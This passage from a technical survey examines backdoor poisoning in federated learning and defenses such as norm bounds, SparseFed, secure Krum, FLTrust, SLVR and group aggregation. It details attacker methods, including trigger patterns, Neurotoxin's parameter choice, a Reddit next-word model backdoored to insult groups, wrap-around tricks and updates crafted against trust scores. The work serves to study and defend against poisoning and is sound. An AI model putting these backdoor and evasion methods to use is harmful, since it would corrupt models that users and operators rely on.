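The digit task had 3,383 clients with 30 per round, and the CIFAR-10 task had 100 clients with 40 per round. For the common targets, the attacker tried to make the model classify ordinary 7s as 1s and green cars as birds. The rare targets were 7s in a European style of handwriting and the Southwest planes.

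The experiments used three attacks that adapt to the bound. In the first, the attacker trains within the bound and then scales up the update, as in the 2019 experiment. The second, Neurotoxin, also avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. The third, Anticipate, simulates several future rounds on the attacker's own machine and picks the update that will work best after honest clients have responded.

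Without a bound, one client could plant a backdoor in one round by scaling its update by a factor of 30 on the digits and 100 on CIFAR-10. Bounds of 4 and 5 prevented this for all three attacks. On the digits, a client with a bound of 4 can move the average by at most 4/30, or about 0.13, which is too little to plant a backdoor in one round.

The results differ if the attacker takes part in more than one round. In the table below, "every round" means that the attacker controls exactly one client in each round's cohort, or 3.3 percent of the cohort on the digits and 2.5 percent on CIFAR-10. Lycklama and colleagues set the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the updates.

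| Attack under the norm bound | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Common target, every round | Success stays below 10% | Success stays below 10% |
| Common target, more malicious clients | Near zero up to 6.6% of the cohort, over 50% at 26.7% | Low up to 5% of the cohort, over 50% at 50% |
| Rare target, one round | Fails | Fails |
| Rare target, every round | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

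Over the 75 rounds on the digits, the attacker can push the average by at most 75/30, or 2.5, times the largest permitted update. An attacker with a common target, such as ordinary 7s, can push by the same amount and still fail, because nearly every honest client has ordinary 7s and corrects the model in each round. Few honest clients have European 7s, so an attack on those meets less correction.

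The same pattern appeared when the researchers switched off the bound, let the attacker plant a backdoor in one round, and then continued training with only honest clients. The common backdoor was almost gone after a few rounds. On the digits, the rare one lasted at least 200 rounds. The researchers also tried images of random noise, which no honest client has. Despite the bound, the model memorized the false labels almost perfectly in less than 100 rounds.

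Large models have to memorize some rare examples to do well on them, so an operator can't simply train them not to memorize. A norm bound tight enough to block every rare backdoor would also keep the model from learning unusual data from honest clients.

### Why a sticker makes a common input rare

An attacker who wants to target ordinary 7s can still benefit from this by adding a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of the image. No honest client has 7s with this pattern in its training data. The attacker trains the model to classify 7s with the pattern as 1s, without changing how it classifies plain 7s.

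Honest clients keep training the model to label plain 7s as 7s, which doesn't conflict with the backdoor. None of their images activates the part of the model that responds to the pattern, so their updates are unlikely to change that part much. In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, adding a pattern raised the attack's success rate by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and by 25 on CIFAR-10, under the same bound that had stopped the attack on plain images.

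The drawback for the attacker is that someone has to put the pattern on the input when the model is in use, whereas a backdoor on European 7s works whenever a person happens to write one.

### How often an attacker gets in

Lycklama and colleagues argue that norm bounds are still worth having, because a lone attacker who is selected once is a much more likely threat than one who is selected in every round. They estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1 percent of all clients to be selected in every round, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment.

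An attacker with fewer devices can also wait. If 0.1 percent of clients are malicious and cohorts have 30 members, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 33, so 75 appearances take about 2,500 rounds. The backdoor may fade between appearances, but Wang and colleagues found that attacks at long intervals still worked if training continued long enough. Larger cohorts don't change the pace much, because the attacker is selected more often but each of its updates counts for less.

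### Choosing the bound

All of these results depend on a well-chosen bound. On the digits, Lycklama and colleagues found that a bound of 1 stopped the attack on common 7s, a bound of 10 was too loose, and a bound of 0.1 slowed training because honest clients had to clip their updates so much. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 5 worked, 30 was too loose, and 1 slowed training. In the 2019 study, which also used handwritten digits, the right bound was 3. The right bound depends on the network, the training settings and the clients' data, so an operator can't copy it from another experiment.

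A bound that works well early in training can also become too loose later, because honest updates usually shrink as the model converges. A fixed bound then lets an attacker send updates that are larger relative to everyone else's.

Lycklama and colleagues therefore based the bound on the median. Each client reports the length of its update, and the server multiplies the median length by 1.5. Without this factor, half of the updates would exceed the bound. If four honest clients report 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and an attacker claims 50, the bound is 0.75. AlphaFL uses the average instead, so one oversized update can inflate its bound.

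The median tolerates false reports from just under half of the clients, so clients don't have to prove that their reported lengths are true, though they must still prove that their updates respect the bound. During training, the rule produced bounds between 0.24 and 0.86 on the digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 on CIFAR-10, and it stopped the attacks on common targets without slowing training. The rule reveals the length of each client's update to the server, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a minor loss of privacy.

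### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Attackers who can't participate throughout training need a backdoor that survives after they leave. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made backdoors last longer by choosing which parameters to change. In a typical round, a small number of parameters account for most of the length of the honest clients' combined update. The attacker finds the $k$ percent of parameters that changed most in the previous round and avoids changing them, so honest clients are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. A small $k$, around 1 percent, worked best.

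In every experiment, the server clipped updates using the tightest bound that didn't slow honest training. The attacker controlled one client per round for a limited number of rounds and then left. A backdoor's lifespan was defined as the number of rounds until its success rate fell below 50 percent. The figures below are for a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments. The attacker wanted it to complete common phrases about groups of people with insults.

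| Setting | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger, 10 clients per round | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |

With ten clients per round, the attacker makes up 10 percent of the cohort whenever it takes part, more than in most of the other experiments. In the last row, it makes up only 1 percent and sent 150 of the run's 300,000 updates. Even the ordinary attack succeeded there, on a phrase that is common in the data.

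This doesn't fit well with the results for images, where backdoors on common inputs failed under a suitable bound, with or without Neurotoxin. The reason may be that a common phrase has many acceptable continuations, so honest clients' text conflicts less with the attacker's version than labeled images do. The high success rates on Reddit comments in the 2020 replication are consistent with this. Operators of phone keyboards should therefore be careful about relying on the near-zero figures from the digit task.

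Neurotoxin makes backdoors last longer but doesn't help an attacker who can't plant one. It is also more sensitive to noise than the ordinary attack. In one test, adding a little noise on top of clipping cut the backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 with Neurotoxin, and from 17 to 13 with the ordinary attack. Honest clients already disturb the parameters that the ordinary attack uses, so extra noise affects it less.

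### Clipping plus sparse updates

If attackers hide in parameters that honest clients rarely change, the server can refuse to change those parameters. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proposed such a defense before Neurotoxin appeared. The server averages the clipped updates and adds the result to a running total. It applies only the $k$ largest entries of this total to the model and saves the others for later rounds.

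This works well with secure aggregation because the server picks the largest entries from the average. Only the clipping has to be checked for each client, and the protocols in the previous sections can do that.

The tests used up to 100,000 simulated clients, with 100 per round and 2 percent of them malicious. Panda and colleagues report that SparseFed reduced the attacker's success by over 97 percent on handwritten characters and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

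They also derived a limit on how far an attacker can move the final model. Let $\rho$ be the most that the malicious clients can add to the combined update in one round, $\Lambda$ the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, and $c$ a limit on how strongly each entry of the gradient reacts to a change in the model. Without sparsification, the final model is within

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + dc)^{\Lambda}\,\rho$$

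of the model that honest training would have produced. The power of $\Lambda$ allows for honest clients amplifying an early error. If the server changes only $k$ entries per round, and these leave out at most $\gamma$ of the combined update, the limit becomes

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

as long as $2k$ is smaller than $d$. Take a model with 1,000 parameters, $c = 1/4$ and $\Lambda = 2$. The first formula gives about $126{,}000\rho$. With $k = 10$, the second gives $72(\rho + 2\gamma)$, which is far smaller unless $\gamma$ is large.

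The formulas show why sparse updates could help, but they guarantee little for a real network. With seven million parameters and the same $c$ and $\Lambda$, the first limit is about six trillion times $\rho$. The second doesn't go to zero even without an attacker, because $\gamma$ remains. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may be loose.

When Zhang and colleagues tested SparseFed against Neurotoxin on Reddit comments, it weakened the attack but didn't stop it, even though SparseFed applies only the largest changes and Neurotoxin avoids them. Part of the reason may be that SparseFed keeps a running total of the changes it hasn't applied. If an attacker keeps pushing a parameter that nobody else touches, the pushes add up until that parameter's total is among the largest, and the server then applies it.

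### Known attacks and small models

A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense is secure, because a different attack may succeed. In 2019, a norm bound of 3 seemed sufficient to stop backdoors on handwritten digits, but a year later an attack with a different choice of target got past clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the evidence for more sophisticated aggregation rules had the same weakness, since their designers had often tested them against very simple attacks. The trimmed mean, one such rule, should in theory tolerate up to 25 percent malicious clients, but on handwritten characters with 10 percent malicious clients, it lost more accuracy than a norm bound did.

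The experimenters also know what the backdoor is, so they can measure its success after every round and pick the bound that brings it to zero. A real operator who doesn't know which inputs the attacker chose can see only whether the bound slows training.

The data is also a stand-in. Companies keep the data from real federated systems private, so researchers split public datasets among simulated clients. The split matters a great deal here because it determines which inputs are rare.

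The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues attacked a 120-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the largest model in SparseFed's tests has 40 million parameters. Lycklama and colleagues tested the median-based bound only on two small image classifiers. A larger model may be easier to backdoor under the same bound, since it has more spare capacity to memorize rare inputs. Sun and colleagues listed the effect of capacity as an open question, and Wang and colleagues expected more capacity to favor the attacker.

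## Running robust aggregation rules on hidden updates

Krum, the median and similarity checks compare clients' updates with one another, so they can detect an update that passes a norm bound but points in a completely different direction from the rest. These rules can be run on hidden updates, but most practical designs save work by revealing something about the updates, trusting another party or weakening the rule.

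### Why comparing costs more than adding

Suppose two servers hold shares of two updates modulo 101. The first update is 7, split into 40 and 68, and the second is 33, split into 90 and 44. The servers can add the updates without communicating, but they need a Beaver triple to multiply them.

To find out which update is larger, each server can subtract its share of the second update from its share of the first, which gives 51 and 24. These are shares of 75, which stands for −26 if numbers above 50 count as negative, so the first update is smaller. Adding 51 and 24 openly would reveal the exact difference, so the servers instead compute the hidden total in binary, including the carries, to learn whether it is above 50. For a 32-bit number, this takes dozens of multiplications.

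Sorting is harder still because an ordinary sorting program uses each result to decide what to compare next, which would reveal the order of the updates. The servers must instead work through a fixed list of comparisons that sorts any input. Batcher's odd-even merge sort, a standard list of this kind, has 1,471 comparisons for 128 values. Using it to compute a coordinate-wise median of 128 updates with a million entries each would take about 1.5 billion comparisons.

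Krum needs fewer comparisons but many multiplications. It uses the distance between every pair of clients, and a cohort of $n = 100$ has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{100 \cdot 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

pairs. If the updates have a million entries, the distances require 4.95 billion squares, whereas a norm bound requires 100 million. After that, the length of the updates hardly matters, because Krum only has to sort 99 distances for each client. With 1,000 clients, however, there are 499,500 pairs.

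Homomorphic encryption has similar difficulties. Adding ciphertexts is fast, but each multiplication takes longer and adds noise that eventually makes the result unreadable. As Fan, Zhu and colleagues point out in *ByzSFL* (2025), the standard version of CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic, can't compare numbers at all. A server can only approximate a comparison with additions and multiplications, for example by repeatedly applying

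$$f(x) = \frac{3x - x^3}{2}$$

Repeating this step moves numbers between 0 and 1 toward 1, and numbers between −1 and 0 toward −1. Four repetitions take 0.5 to 0.999, but 0.1 needs eight to reach 0.998, so comparing nearly equal values takes the most repetitions.

### Krum with two servers

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) avoids hidden comparisons by letting one of two servers see the distances between updates. Each client splits its update into two shares, one for each server. The servers subtract the shares for each pair of clients, square the differences using Beaver triples prepared in advance, and reveal the resulting distances only to the second server.

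The second server runs Krum on the plaintext distances. It gives each selected client a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, then splits the weights into shares. The servers multiply the hidden weights by the hidden updates, and the first server receives the sum. The result is the same as running Krum on the plain updates. The method also works for other rules that need only distances, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates to the second server.

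The protocol adds little work for clients, who upload about twice as much data as they would without protection. He et al. simulated it on a laptop with five clients and a network of 1.2 million parameters, and found that Krum added moderate overhead. They measured only time in this simulation because they wanted to make existing rules private rather than improve them.

Five clients form only ten pairs, though, while 100 clients form 4,950. In the published algorithm, the servers exchange masked differences for every pair. With 100 clients, a million entries per update and 8 bytes per entry, each server would send at least 39.6 gigabytes. This would take more than five minutes at the 1 gigabit per second that He and colleagues assume.

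He and colleagues also suggest that clients can share real numbers by adding large random noise, without first converting them to whole numbers. But their privacy theorem requires each share to be independent of the update, which is true for random numbers modulo $q$ but not for noise of limited size. If the noise lies between 0 and 1,000, a share of 1,008 reveals that the update is at least 8.

### Krum among the clients

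*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) presents BREA, a protocol that needs only one server because the clients compute the distances between updates. Each client hides its update as the constant term of a random polynomial of degree $T$ and sends each client the polynomial's value at a different point. Up to $T$ clients can pool these values without learning anything about the update.

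For example, suppose $T = 1$, A hides its update of 4 in $4 + 3x$, and B hides its update of 7 in $7 + 5x$. Three clients receive the values of both polynomials at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, respectively.

| Point | Share of A's update | Share of B's update | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 49 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 81 |

The clients send the squared differences to the server. These lie on the curve $(3 + 2x)^2$, and three points are enough for the server to find it. Its value at $x = 0$ is 9, the squared distance between 4 and 7. For longer updates, each client adds up the squared differences for all entries, so it still sends one number per pair.

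The server then runs Multi-Krum, which repeats Krum until it has picked $m$ updates, and announces its selection. The clients add up their shares of the selected updates and return the totals, and the server uses these to recover the sum. If the server has selected only one update, honest clients can refuse to return their totals, because the sum would be that update.

Malicious clients may return false results, so the server needs extra points to correct them. With $A$ malicious clients and $D$ dropouts, the cohort must have at least

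$$N \ge 2A + 1 + \max(m+2,\; D+2T)$$

clients. So and colleagues tested BREA on handwritten digits with $N = 40$, $A = 12$, $T = 7$ and $m = 13$. The formula allows only one dropout with these settings, which is far too few for phones.

In the test, the 12 malicious clients sent random vectors. Under this attack, ordinary averaging failed, while BREA was about as accurate as ordinary averaging without attackers. But random vectors are a crude attack, and a norm bound would probably have stopped them too. The proof that training converges also assumes that all clients' data comes from the same distribution, which makes large distances between honest updates unlikely.

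BREA requires a lot of communication and computation from clients. With 100 clients and updates of a million 32-bit entries, each client sends about 400 megabytes of shares and computes all 4,950 pairwise distances. A variant, also described by So and colleagues, packs several distances into one polynomial. This reduces the server's work, but each client still has to compute every distance.

A more serious problem is that the protocol's commitments can reveal a client's update. To prove that its shares are consistent, a client publishes $\psi^{w}$ for each entry $w$ of its update, where $\psi$ is a public number. So and colleagues argue that nobody can recover $w$, because this would require computing a discrete logarithm. But they round entries to multiples of 1/1024 in their main tests, so an entry between −1 and 1 has only 2,049 possible values, and anyone who receives the commitments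 can try them all. The Pedersen commitments in ACORN prevent this by including a random factor.

Malicious clients can also exploit wrap-around, as they could in ACORN without range proofs. So and colleagues assume that the modulus is large enough to avoid wrap-around, but BREA doesn't stop a malicious client from choosing huge entries. If four parameters are zero in every honest update, perhaps because they belong to words that no honest client typed, an attacker can set them to four numbers whose squares add up to the modulus. That sum wraps around to zero, so those entries add nothing to the computed distances between the attacker's update and the honest ones.

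### Clustering and trust scores

FLAME, a defense against backdoors by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2022), also compares every pair of clients, but by the angle between their updates. It groups similar updates into clusters, keeps the majority cluster, clips its updates to the median length and adds noise. Two servers can run FLAME on secret shares, but they must make the same 4,950 comparisons between clients as Krum and then do the clustering.

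FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), compares each update with a single reference. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to get a reference update $g^*$, then gives client $i$ the trust score

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle g^*, u_i \rangle}{\lVert g^* \rVert\, \lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The server scales every update to the length of $g^*$ and averages them, using the scores as weights.

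With 100 clients, this takes only 100 similarity scores. The reference is also public, so the servers can compute $\langle g^*, u_i \rangle$ by adding multiples of their shares, without multiplying hidden values together. Computing the length of $u_i$, dividing and comparing with zero still require MPC. Researchers can test rules such as FLTrust under MPC with SafeFL, a 2023 framework that connects the machine-learning library PyTorch to existing MPC protocols.

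FLTrust is much slower under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows both additions and multiplications. Fan and colleagues built such a version to compare with ByzSFL, and it took 3,224 seconds per round for a model with only 19,000 parameters, while ByzSFL took 38.

Lancelot, a 2024 system, runs rules such as Krum under fully homomorphic encryption without comparing ciphertexts. The server computes encrypted distances, and a separate party with the decryption key sorts them and returns an encrypted list of the updates to keep. This is faster because one party sees the distances, as in the protocol by He and colleagues.

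### A robust rule built from sums

Some robust rules can do without distances between clients. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed RFA, which approximates the geometric median. This is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - u_i \rVert$$

An outlier affects it much less than it affects the average, where distances count squared. RFA finds the point by computing a weighted average several times. The server sends out its current estimate $v$, and each client calculates its own weight, $\beta_i = 1/\lVert v - u_i \rVert$. (A lower limit on the distance prevents division by zero.) The next estimate is

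$$v' = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i u_i}{\sum_i \beta_i}$$

The numerator and denominator are both sums, so ordinary secure aggregation can compute them. For the updates 4, 7 and 60, the first estimate is the average, 23.7. The next four are 16.4, 11.7, 8.9 and 7.6, which approach the median of 7. Each estimate requires another secure aggregation, so four estimates take about four times as much communication as one.

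RFA is vulnerable because clients calculate their own weights. In the first step, C's weight for its update of 60 should be 1/36.3, or about 0.03. If C claims a weight of 1 instead, the estimate rises to 54.6. Secure aggregation hides the false weight along with the update. He et al. therefore conclude that RFA is robust only if the attacker poisons a client's data and otherwise follows the protocol.

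### Clients that prove their weights

ByzSFL deals with this problem by making clients prove that they computed their weights correctly. Each client computes its own weight, an FLTrust score, on the unencrypted update, which takes a fraction of a second. The client then multiplies its update by the weight, encrypts the result, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the formula.

One server checks the proofs and adds the ciphertexts, so the encryption only has to support addition. Another server has the decryption key and sees only the total. As with secret-shared Krum, privacy depends on the two servers not colluding.

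The proofs are always 803 bytes long, but the encrypted updates are large because each entry gets its own ciphertext of nearly 500 bytes. With 304,000 parameters, a client sends 128 megabytes, more than 100 times as much as ACORN-detect needs for an update of similar length.

Encryption and decryption take most of the time. For 304,000 parameters, a client needs 76 seconds to encrypt its update and 8.4 seconds to generate the proof, and the second server needs 78 seconds to decrypt the total. For 19,000 parameters and 128 clients, the first server spends 18 seconds adding ciphertexts and 47 seconds checking proofs.

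The proof time seems too short. The protocol requires the proof to also show that the client encrypted the right values. Proving a calculation normally takes much longer than doing it, but here the proof took about a ninth as long as the encryption. The benchmarked proof may therefore not cover all of the encryption. If it doesn't, a client could prove a weight for one update and encrypt another.

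Even a complete proof would only show that the weight matches the update, which the attacker can still choose. Fan and colleagues argue that a malicious update will differ from the reference and therefore get little weight. But every client receives the reference to compute its score, so an attacker can use it to design an update.

Suppose the reference has length 1. The attacker picks a harmful direction at a right angle to it and sends an update at 45 degrees to both. The update's score is about 0.71. After scaling and weighting, the update adds 0.5 in the harmful direction, before the server divides by the sum of all the scores. This is the most that an attacker can add at a right angle with one update. The strategy suits backdoors on rare inputs, since the reference dataset probably doesn't contain those inputs. Fan and colleagues measured time and traffic but did not test ByzSFL against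 poisoning.

### Testing updates on other clients' data

FLTrust's clean dataset has to resemble the clients' data, which the server can't see. SLVR, a system by Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), uses the clients' own data instead. Clients secret-share their updates and a small part of their training data among several computing parties. These parties test each update on other clients' examples under MPC, without seeing the updates, the examples or the results.

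SLVR scores an update by how much it improves the model's accuracy on the data of a randomly chosen committee of clients. The committee has $2m_c + 1$ members, where $m_c$ is the maximum number of malicious clients, so most members are honest. The computing parties discard each update's highest and lowest scores, average the rest, and keep the updates with the best averages. They also limit the norm of updates using a bound based on the median norm.

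With ten malicious clients out of 100, the committee has 21 members, and SLVR discards five scores at each end. More than five malicious clients end up on the committee in about 0.5 percent of draws. SLVR rejects ten updates in every round, even if no client is malicious.

Choi and colleagues tested several defenses with 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious. The defenses usually did about equally well against simple attacks, such as flipping labels or reversing updates. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds of an attack adapted to each defense. For SLVR, the attackers could also set the scores that their own data gave to other clients.

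| Dataset | Norm bound based on the median | Best check using public data | SLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 88.3% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 70.9% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 19.8% | 43.1% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 21.8% | 29.1% | 73.3% |

The norm bound did much worse here than in the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where the share of malicious clients was at most a tenth as large. If Shejwalkar and colleagues are right about how many phones an attacker can control, SLVR matters more for small groups of institutions than for phone keyboards.

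All the attacks in the table aim to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor on rare inputs barely changes accuracy on other clients' data, so SLVR's score would probably not detect it.

Choi and colleagues also simulated clients whose data changed from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. The norm bounds rejected the honest updates from these clients because they were much larger than the rest. SLVR accepted enough of them for the model to learn the new data, but only when its own norm bound was switched off.

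Running a neural network under MPC is slow. The benchmarks use three semi-honest computing parties, ten validation examples and a simulated long-distance network with a 20-millisecond delay.

| Model, 20 clients | Norm check | Accuracy check | Selecting the best updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (small) | 9 s | 175 s | 24 s |
| ResNet-18 (larger) | 818 s | 3,471 s | 24 s |

The accuracy check takes almost an hour for ResNet-18, and that time may cover only one client's update. When the number of clients rises from 10 to 20, the committee grows from three members to five, and the time rises by the same proportion, two thirds. If the benchmark covered every client, the number of tests would more than triple, from 30 to 100. Different machines could check different clients at the same time, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that SLVR doesn't yet scale well to more clients or larger models.

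Collusion among the computing parties also exposes more client data in SLVR than in most other protocols, because it reveals the training examples that clients shared for validation as well as their updates.

### Robust rules across small groups

A simpler approach is to divide the cohort into groups and run secure aggregation separately in each one. The server sees one sum per group and can apply a median, Krum or any other rule to the sums without further cryptography. With 100 clients in groups of ten, Krum needs 45 pairwise distances instead of 4,950.

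But a single malicious client can spoil the sum of its whole group. If a fraction $p$ of clients is malicious and the server forms groups of $g$ clients at random, the chance that a group contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^g$$

| Clients per group | 1% malicious | 5% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99% |

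A median over groups works only if fewer than half of the groups contain an attacker. If 5 percent of 1,000 clients are malicious, groups of ten give 100 sums, about 40 of which are contaminated, and the median usually still works. Groups of 20 give 50 sums, about 32 of which are contaminated, so the attackers control the median. Groups can have at most about 13 clients when 5 percent of clients are malicious, 68 when 1 percent are, and three when 20 percent are.

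Privacy and robustness conflict directly because larger groups reveal less about each client but make an attacker harder to detect. Averaging ten updates shrinks one attacker's contribution to a tenth, while the random differences between honest groups are still about a third as large as those between individual honest updates. A norm bound on each client's update limits the damage, but it also makes contaminated groups harder to recognize.

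The server can't avoid the conflict by placing clients in several overlapping groups, because it could then work out individual updates from the group sums. If A's and B's updates add up to 11, A's and C's to 9, and B's and C's to 12, then A's update must be (11 + 9 − 12)/2, or 4.

Group assignment also has to be fair. A malicious server could put one honest client in a group of accomplices and subtract their updates from the group's total to recover the honest client's update. Attackers who choose their own groups could spread out to contaminate as many as possible. *ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) assigns groups with verifiable random functions. Each client uses a secret key to generate a random number along with a proof that anyone can check, so neither the client nor the server can choose the result.

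ClusterGuard then filters the group sums by length and direction. Zhao and colleagues report that when 20 percent of clients are malicious, the model's accuracy is close to that of one trained without attackers. They also report that their secure aggregation is more than twice as fast as advanced earlier methods.

However, they assume fewer attackers than groups, so that at least one group is clean. If 20 percent of clients are malicious, groups must have fewer than five members on average. With groups of four, 59 percent of the groups would contain an attacker, so the filters would have to recognize a clean minority. Each honest client's update would also be hidden among only three others.

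*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) combines groups of clients with two servers. It scores each group by how far it deviates from the rest and gives clients credits or penalties over many rounds. It doesn't use encryption, and its reported overhead is 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 megabytes of communication per round.

DSFL grew out of a flaw in an earlier system called LSFL. An LSFL client adds noise $\epsilon$ to its update $w$, sending $w + \epsilon$ to one server and $w - \epsilon$ to the other. To help find outliers, the second server computes

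$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - \epsilon) - \bar w$$

for every client, where $\bar w$ is the average update, and sends the results to the first server. If a single client tells the first server its own $w - \epsilon$, that server can solve for $\bar w$, then for every other client's second share, and so recover all the updates.

In tests with up to 30 percent malicious clients, DSFL reached 97 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain averaging fell to 9 percent under a moderate attack. The threat model covers clients that send noise or flip labels, but it barely addresses an attacker who behaves well to earn credits and then adds a backdoor within the normal range. When 30 percent of clients are malicious, even groups of two contain an attacker 51 percent of the time, so DSFL can't rely on a majority of clean groups.

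### Proofs that the server applied the rule

Robust aggregation also depends on the server to apply the rule, and a dishonest server could ignore it and include an accomplice's update. In BREA, for example, only the server learns the distances between updates, so clients cannot check that the selection it announces is the one Multi-Krum would have made.

In *Kick Bad Guys Out!* by Han, Wu and colleagues (2023), the server looks for suspicious updates and gives clients a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the detection procedure as agreed. The proof hides the updates from the clients who check it, but the server sees every update. Such a system can be verifiable and robust without giving clients the privacy of secure aggregation.

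In ByzSFL, by contrast, clients prove that their weights are correct, but nobody proves that the first server rejected the clients whose proofs failed. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this server could accept an invalid proof from a colluding client.

MPC can protect against both risks, because parties that hold only shares can also check one another's calculations. SLVR's security theorem covers a malicious minority of computing parties, and the honest parties stop if they detect cheating. The benchmarks assume that all three parties follow the protocol, so the extra checks would lengthen an accuracy test that already takes almost an hour.

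## What the checks themselves reveal about clients

Several protocols that run Krum on hidden updates let a server see the distances between clients' updates. Their security proofs show that the server learns nothing else, but not how much it can infer from those distances. The proofs have the same limitation for every other value that a check discloses.

### From a single bit to the whole update

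The table below orders checks roughly from least to most revealing. Most of the systems appeared in earlier sections, but three are new. The first, ByzSecAgg, is a more efficient successor to BREA. Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *PriRoAgg* that it also shows the server all pairwise distances. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme in which one of two servers sees how similar each update is to a reference. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) give the server every update but make it prove publicly that it filtered and averaged them correctly.

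| Disclosed about each client | Systems | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AlphaFL | – |
| Whether the update passed | EIFFeL, RoFL | All parties |
| Length of the update | RoFL with a median-based bound | The server |
| Cosine with a reference | Wu and colleagues | One of two servers |
| Distance to every other client | BREA, ByzSecAgg | The server |
| Distance to every other client | Krum by He and colleagues | One of two servers |
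| Sum of the client's group | ClusterGuard | The server |
| The full update | *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Lesaignoux and colleagues | The server |

A check's result needn't reveal anything about honest clients. If the norm bound is public, they clip their updates to it and always pass, so only cheaters fail. But EIFFeL supports any test made of additions and multiplications, so a malicious server could announce the test "entry 57 of the update is positive" and learn one chosen bit about every client. Clients should therefore refuse tests that they can't satisfy by clipping.

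Rules that compare clients can also reveal information about honest ones. For example, Krum never selected the honest clients with photos of Southwest planes, so a server that sees which clients Krum selects could infer that those clients have unusual data.

### Whether an update's length is sensitive

RoFL's median-based method requires telling the server the length of each update. Lycklama and colleagues write that this affects privacy "only marginally", but they don't support the claim with a measurement.

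The claim is plausible for a server that follows the protocol. An update's length reveals little about its million parameters, since countless different updates have the same length. But it does reveal something about how well the model fits a client's data. In the tests of SLVR, clients whose data had changed sent much larger updates than the rest. A server that recorded lengths over many rounds could detect that a client's data had changed, but not what the new data was.

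A malicious server could learn more by sending all clients the same crafted model, designed to produce a gradient of zero unless a client's data has a certain feature. The length of each client's update would then show whether that client has the feature, while the sum would show only that at least one client does. Comparing hashes of the model wouldn't expose the attack, because all clients receive the same model. The claim is therefore too optimistic for RoFL, which is meant to protect updates even from a malicious server.

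The server can find the median update length without learning any client's individual length. Lycklama and colleagues mention private protocols for this. In a simple version, the server sends a value, each client answers 1 if its update is longer and 0 if not, and secure aggregation adds up the answers. Ten such questions narrow the median to about a thousandth of the initial range. Each question requires another secure aggregation, but only of a single number, and a range proof can stop clients from answering 50 instead of 1.

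### How distances give away an update

Distances reveal much more if the server knows some of the updates, for example because it colludes with the clients that sent them. Let $v$ be the victim's update and $p$ and $q$ two known updates. Subtracting the squared distances gives

$$\lVert v-p \rVert^2 - \lVert v-q \rVert^2 = 2\langle q-p,\, v\rangle + \lVert p \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert v \rVert^2$ cancels, which leaves a linear equation in the unknown $v$.

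Suppose the model has two parameters and the colluders' updates are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances from the victim's update to these are 25, 20 and 18. If the victim's update is $(x, y)$, the first two distances give $25 - 20 = 2x - 1$, so $x = 3$. The first and third give $25 - 18 = 2y - 1$, so $y = 4$, and the server has recovered the whole update.

To do this for $d$ parameters, the server needs $d + 1$ known updates, which is unrealistic when $d$ is in the millions. With $k + 1$ known updates, it learns the victim's projection onto the $k$ directions that these updates span, and the length of the remainder. BREA's main test allowed for seven colluding clients, which could give the server six directions if they shared their updates with it. If the model has a million parameters and the directions are random, the projection contains on average six millionths of the update's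 squared length.

Clients colluding with the server can choose updates that reveal specific parts of honest clients' updates. For example, one colluder can send only zeros while six others each send a vector with a single nonzero entry, each in a different position. From the distances, the server can then compute those six entries in every honest client's update. In a model whose inputs are words, such an entry can show whether a client typed a particular word. A colluder could also send the gradient of a specific photo, and how closely a client's update aligns with it would suggest whether that client trained on something similar. This works even if Krum rejects the colluders' updates, because the server needs the distances before it can reject anyone.

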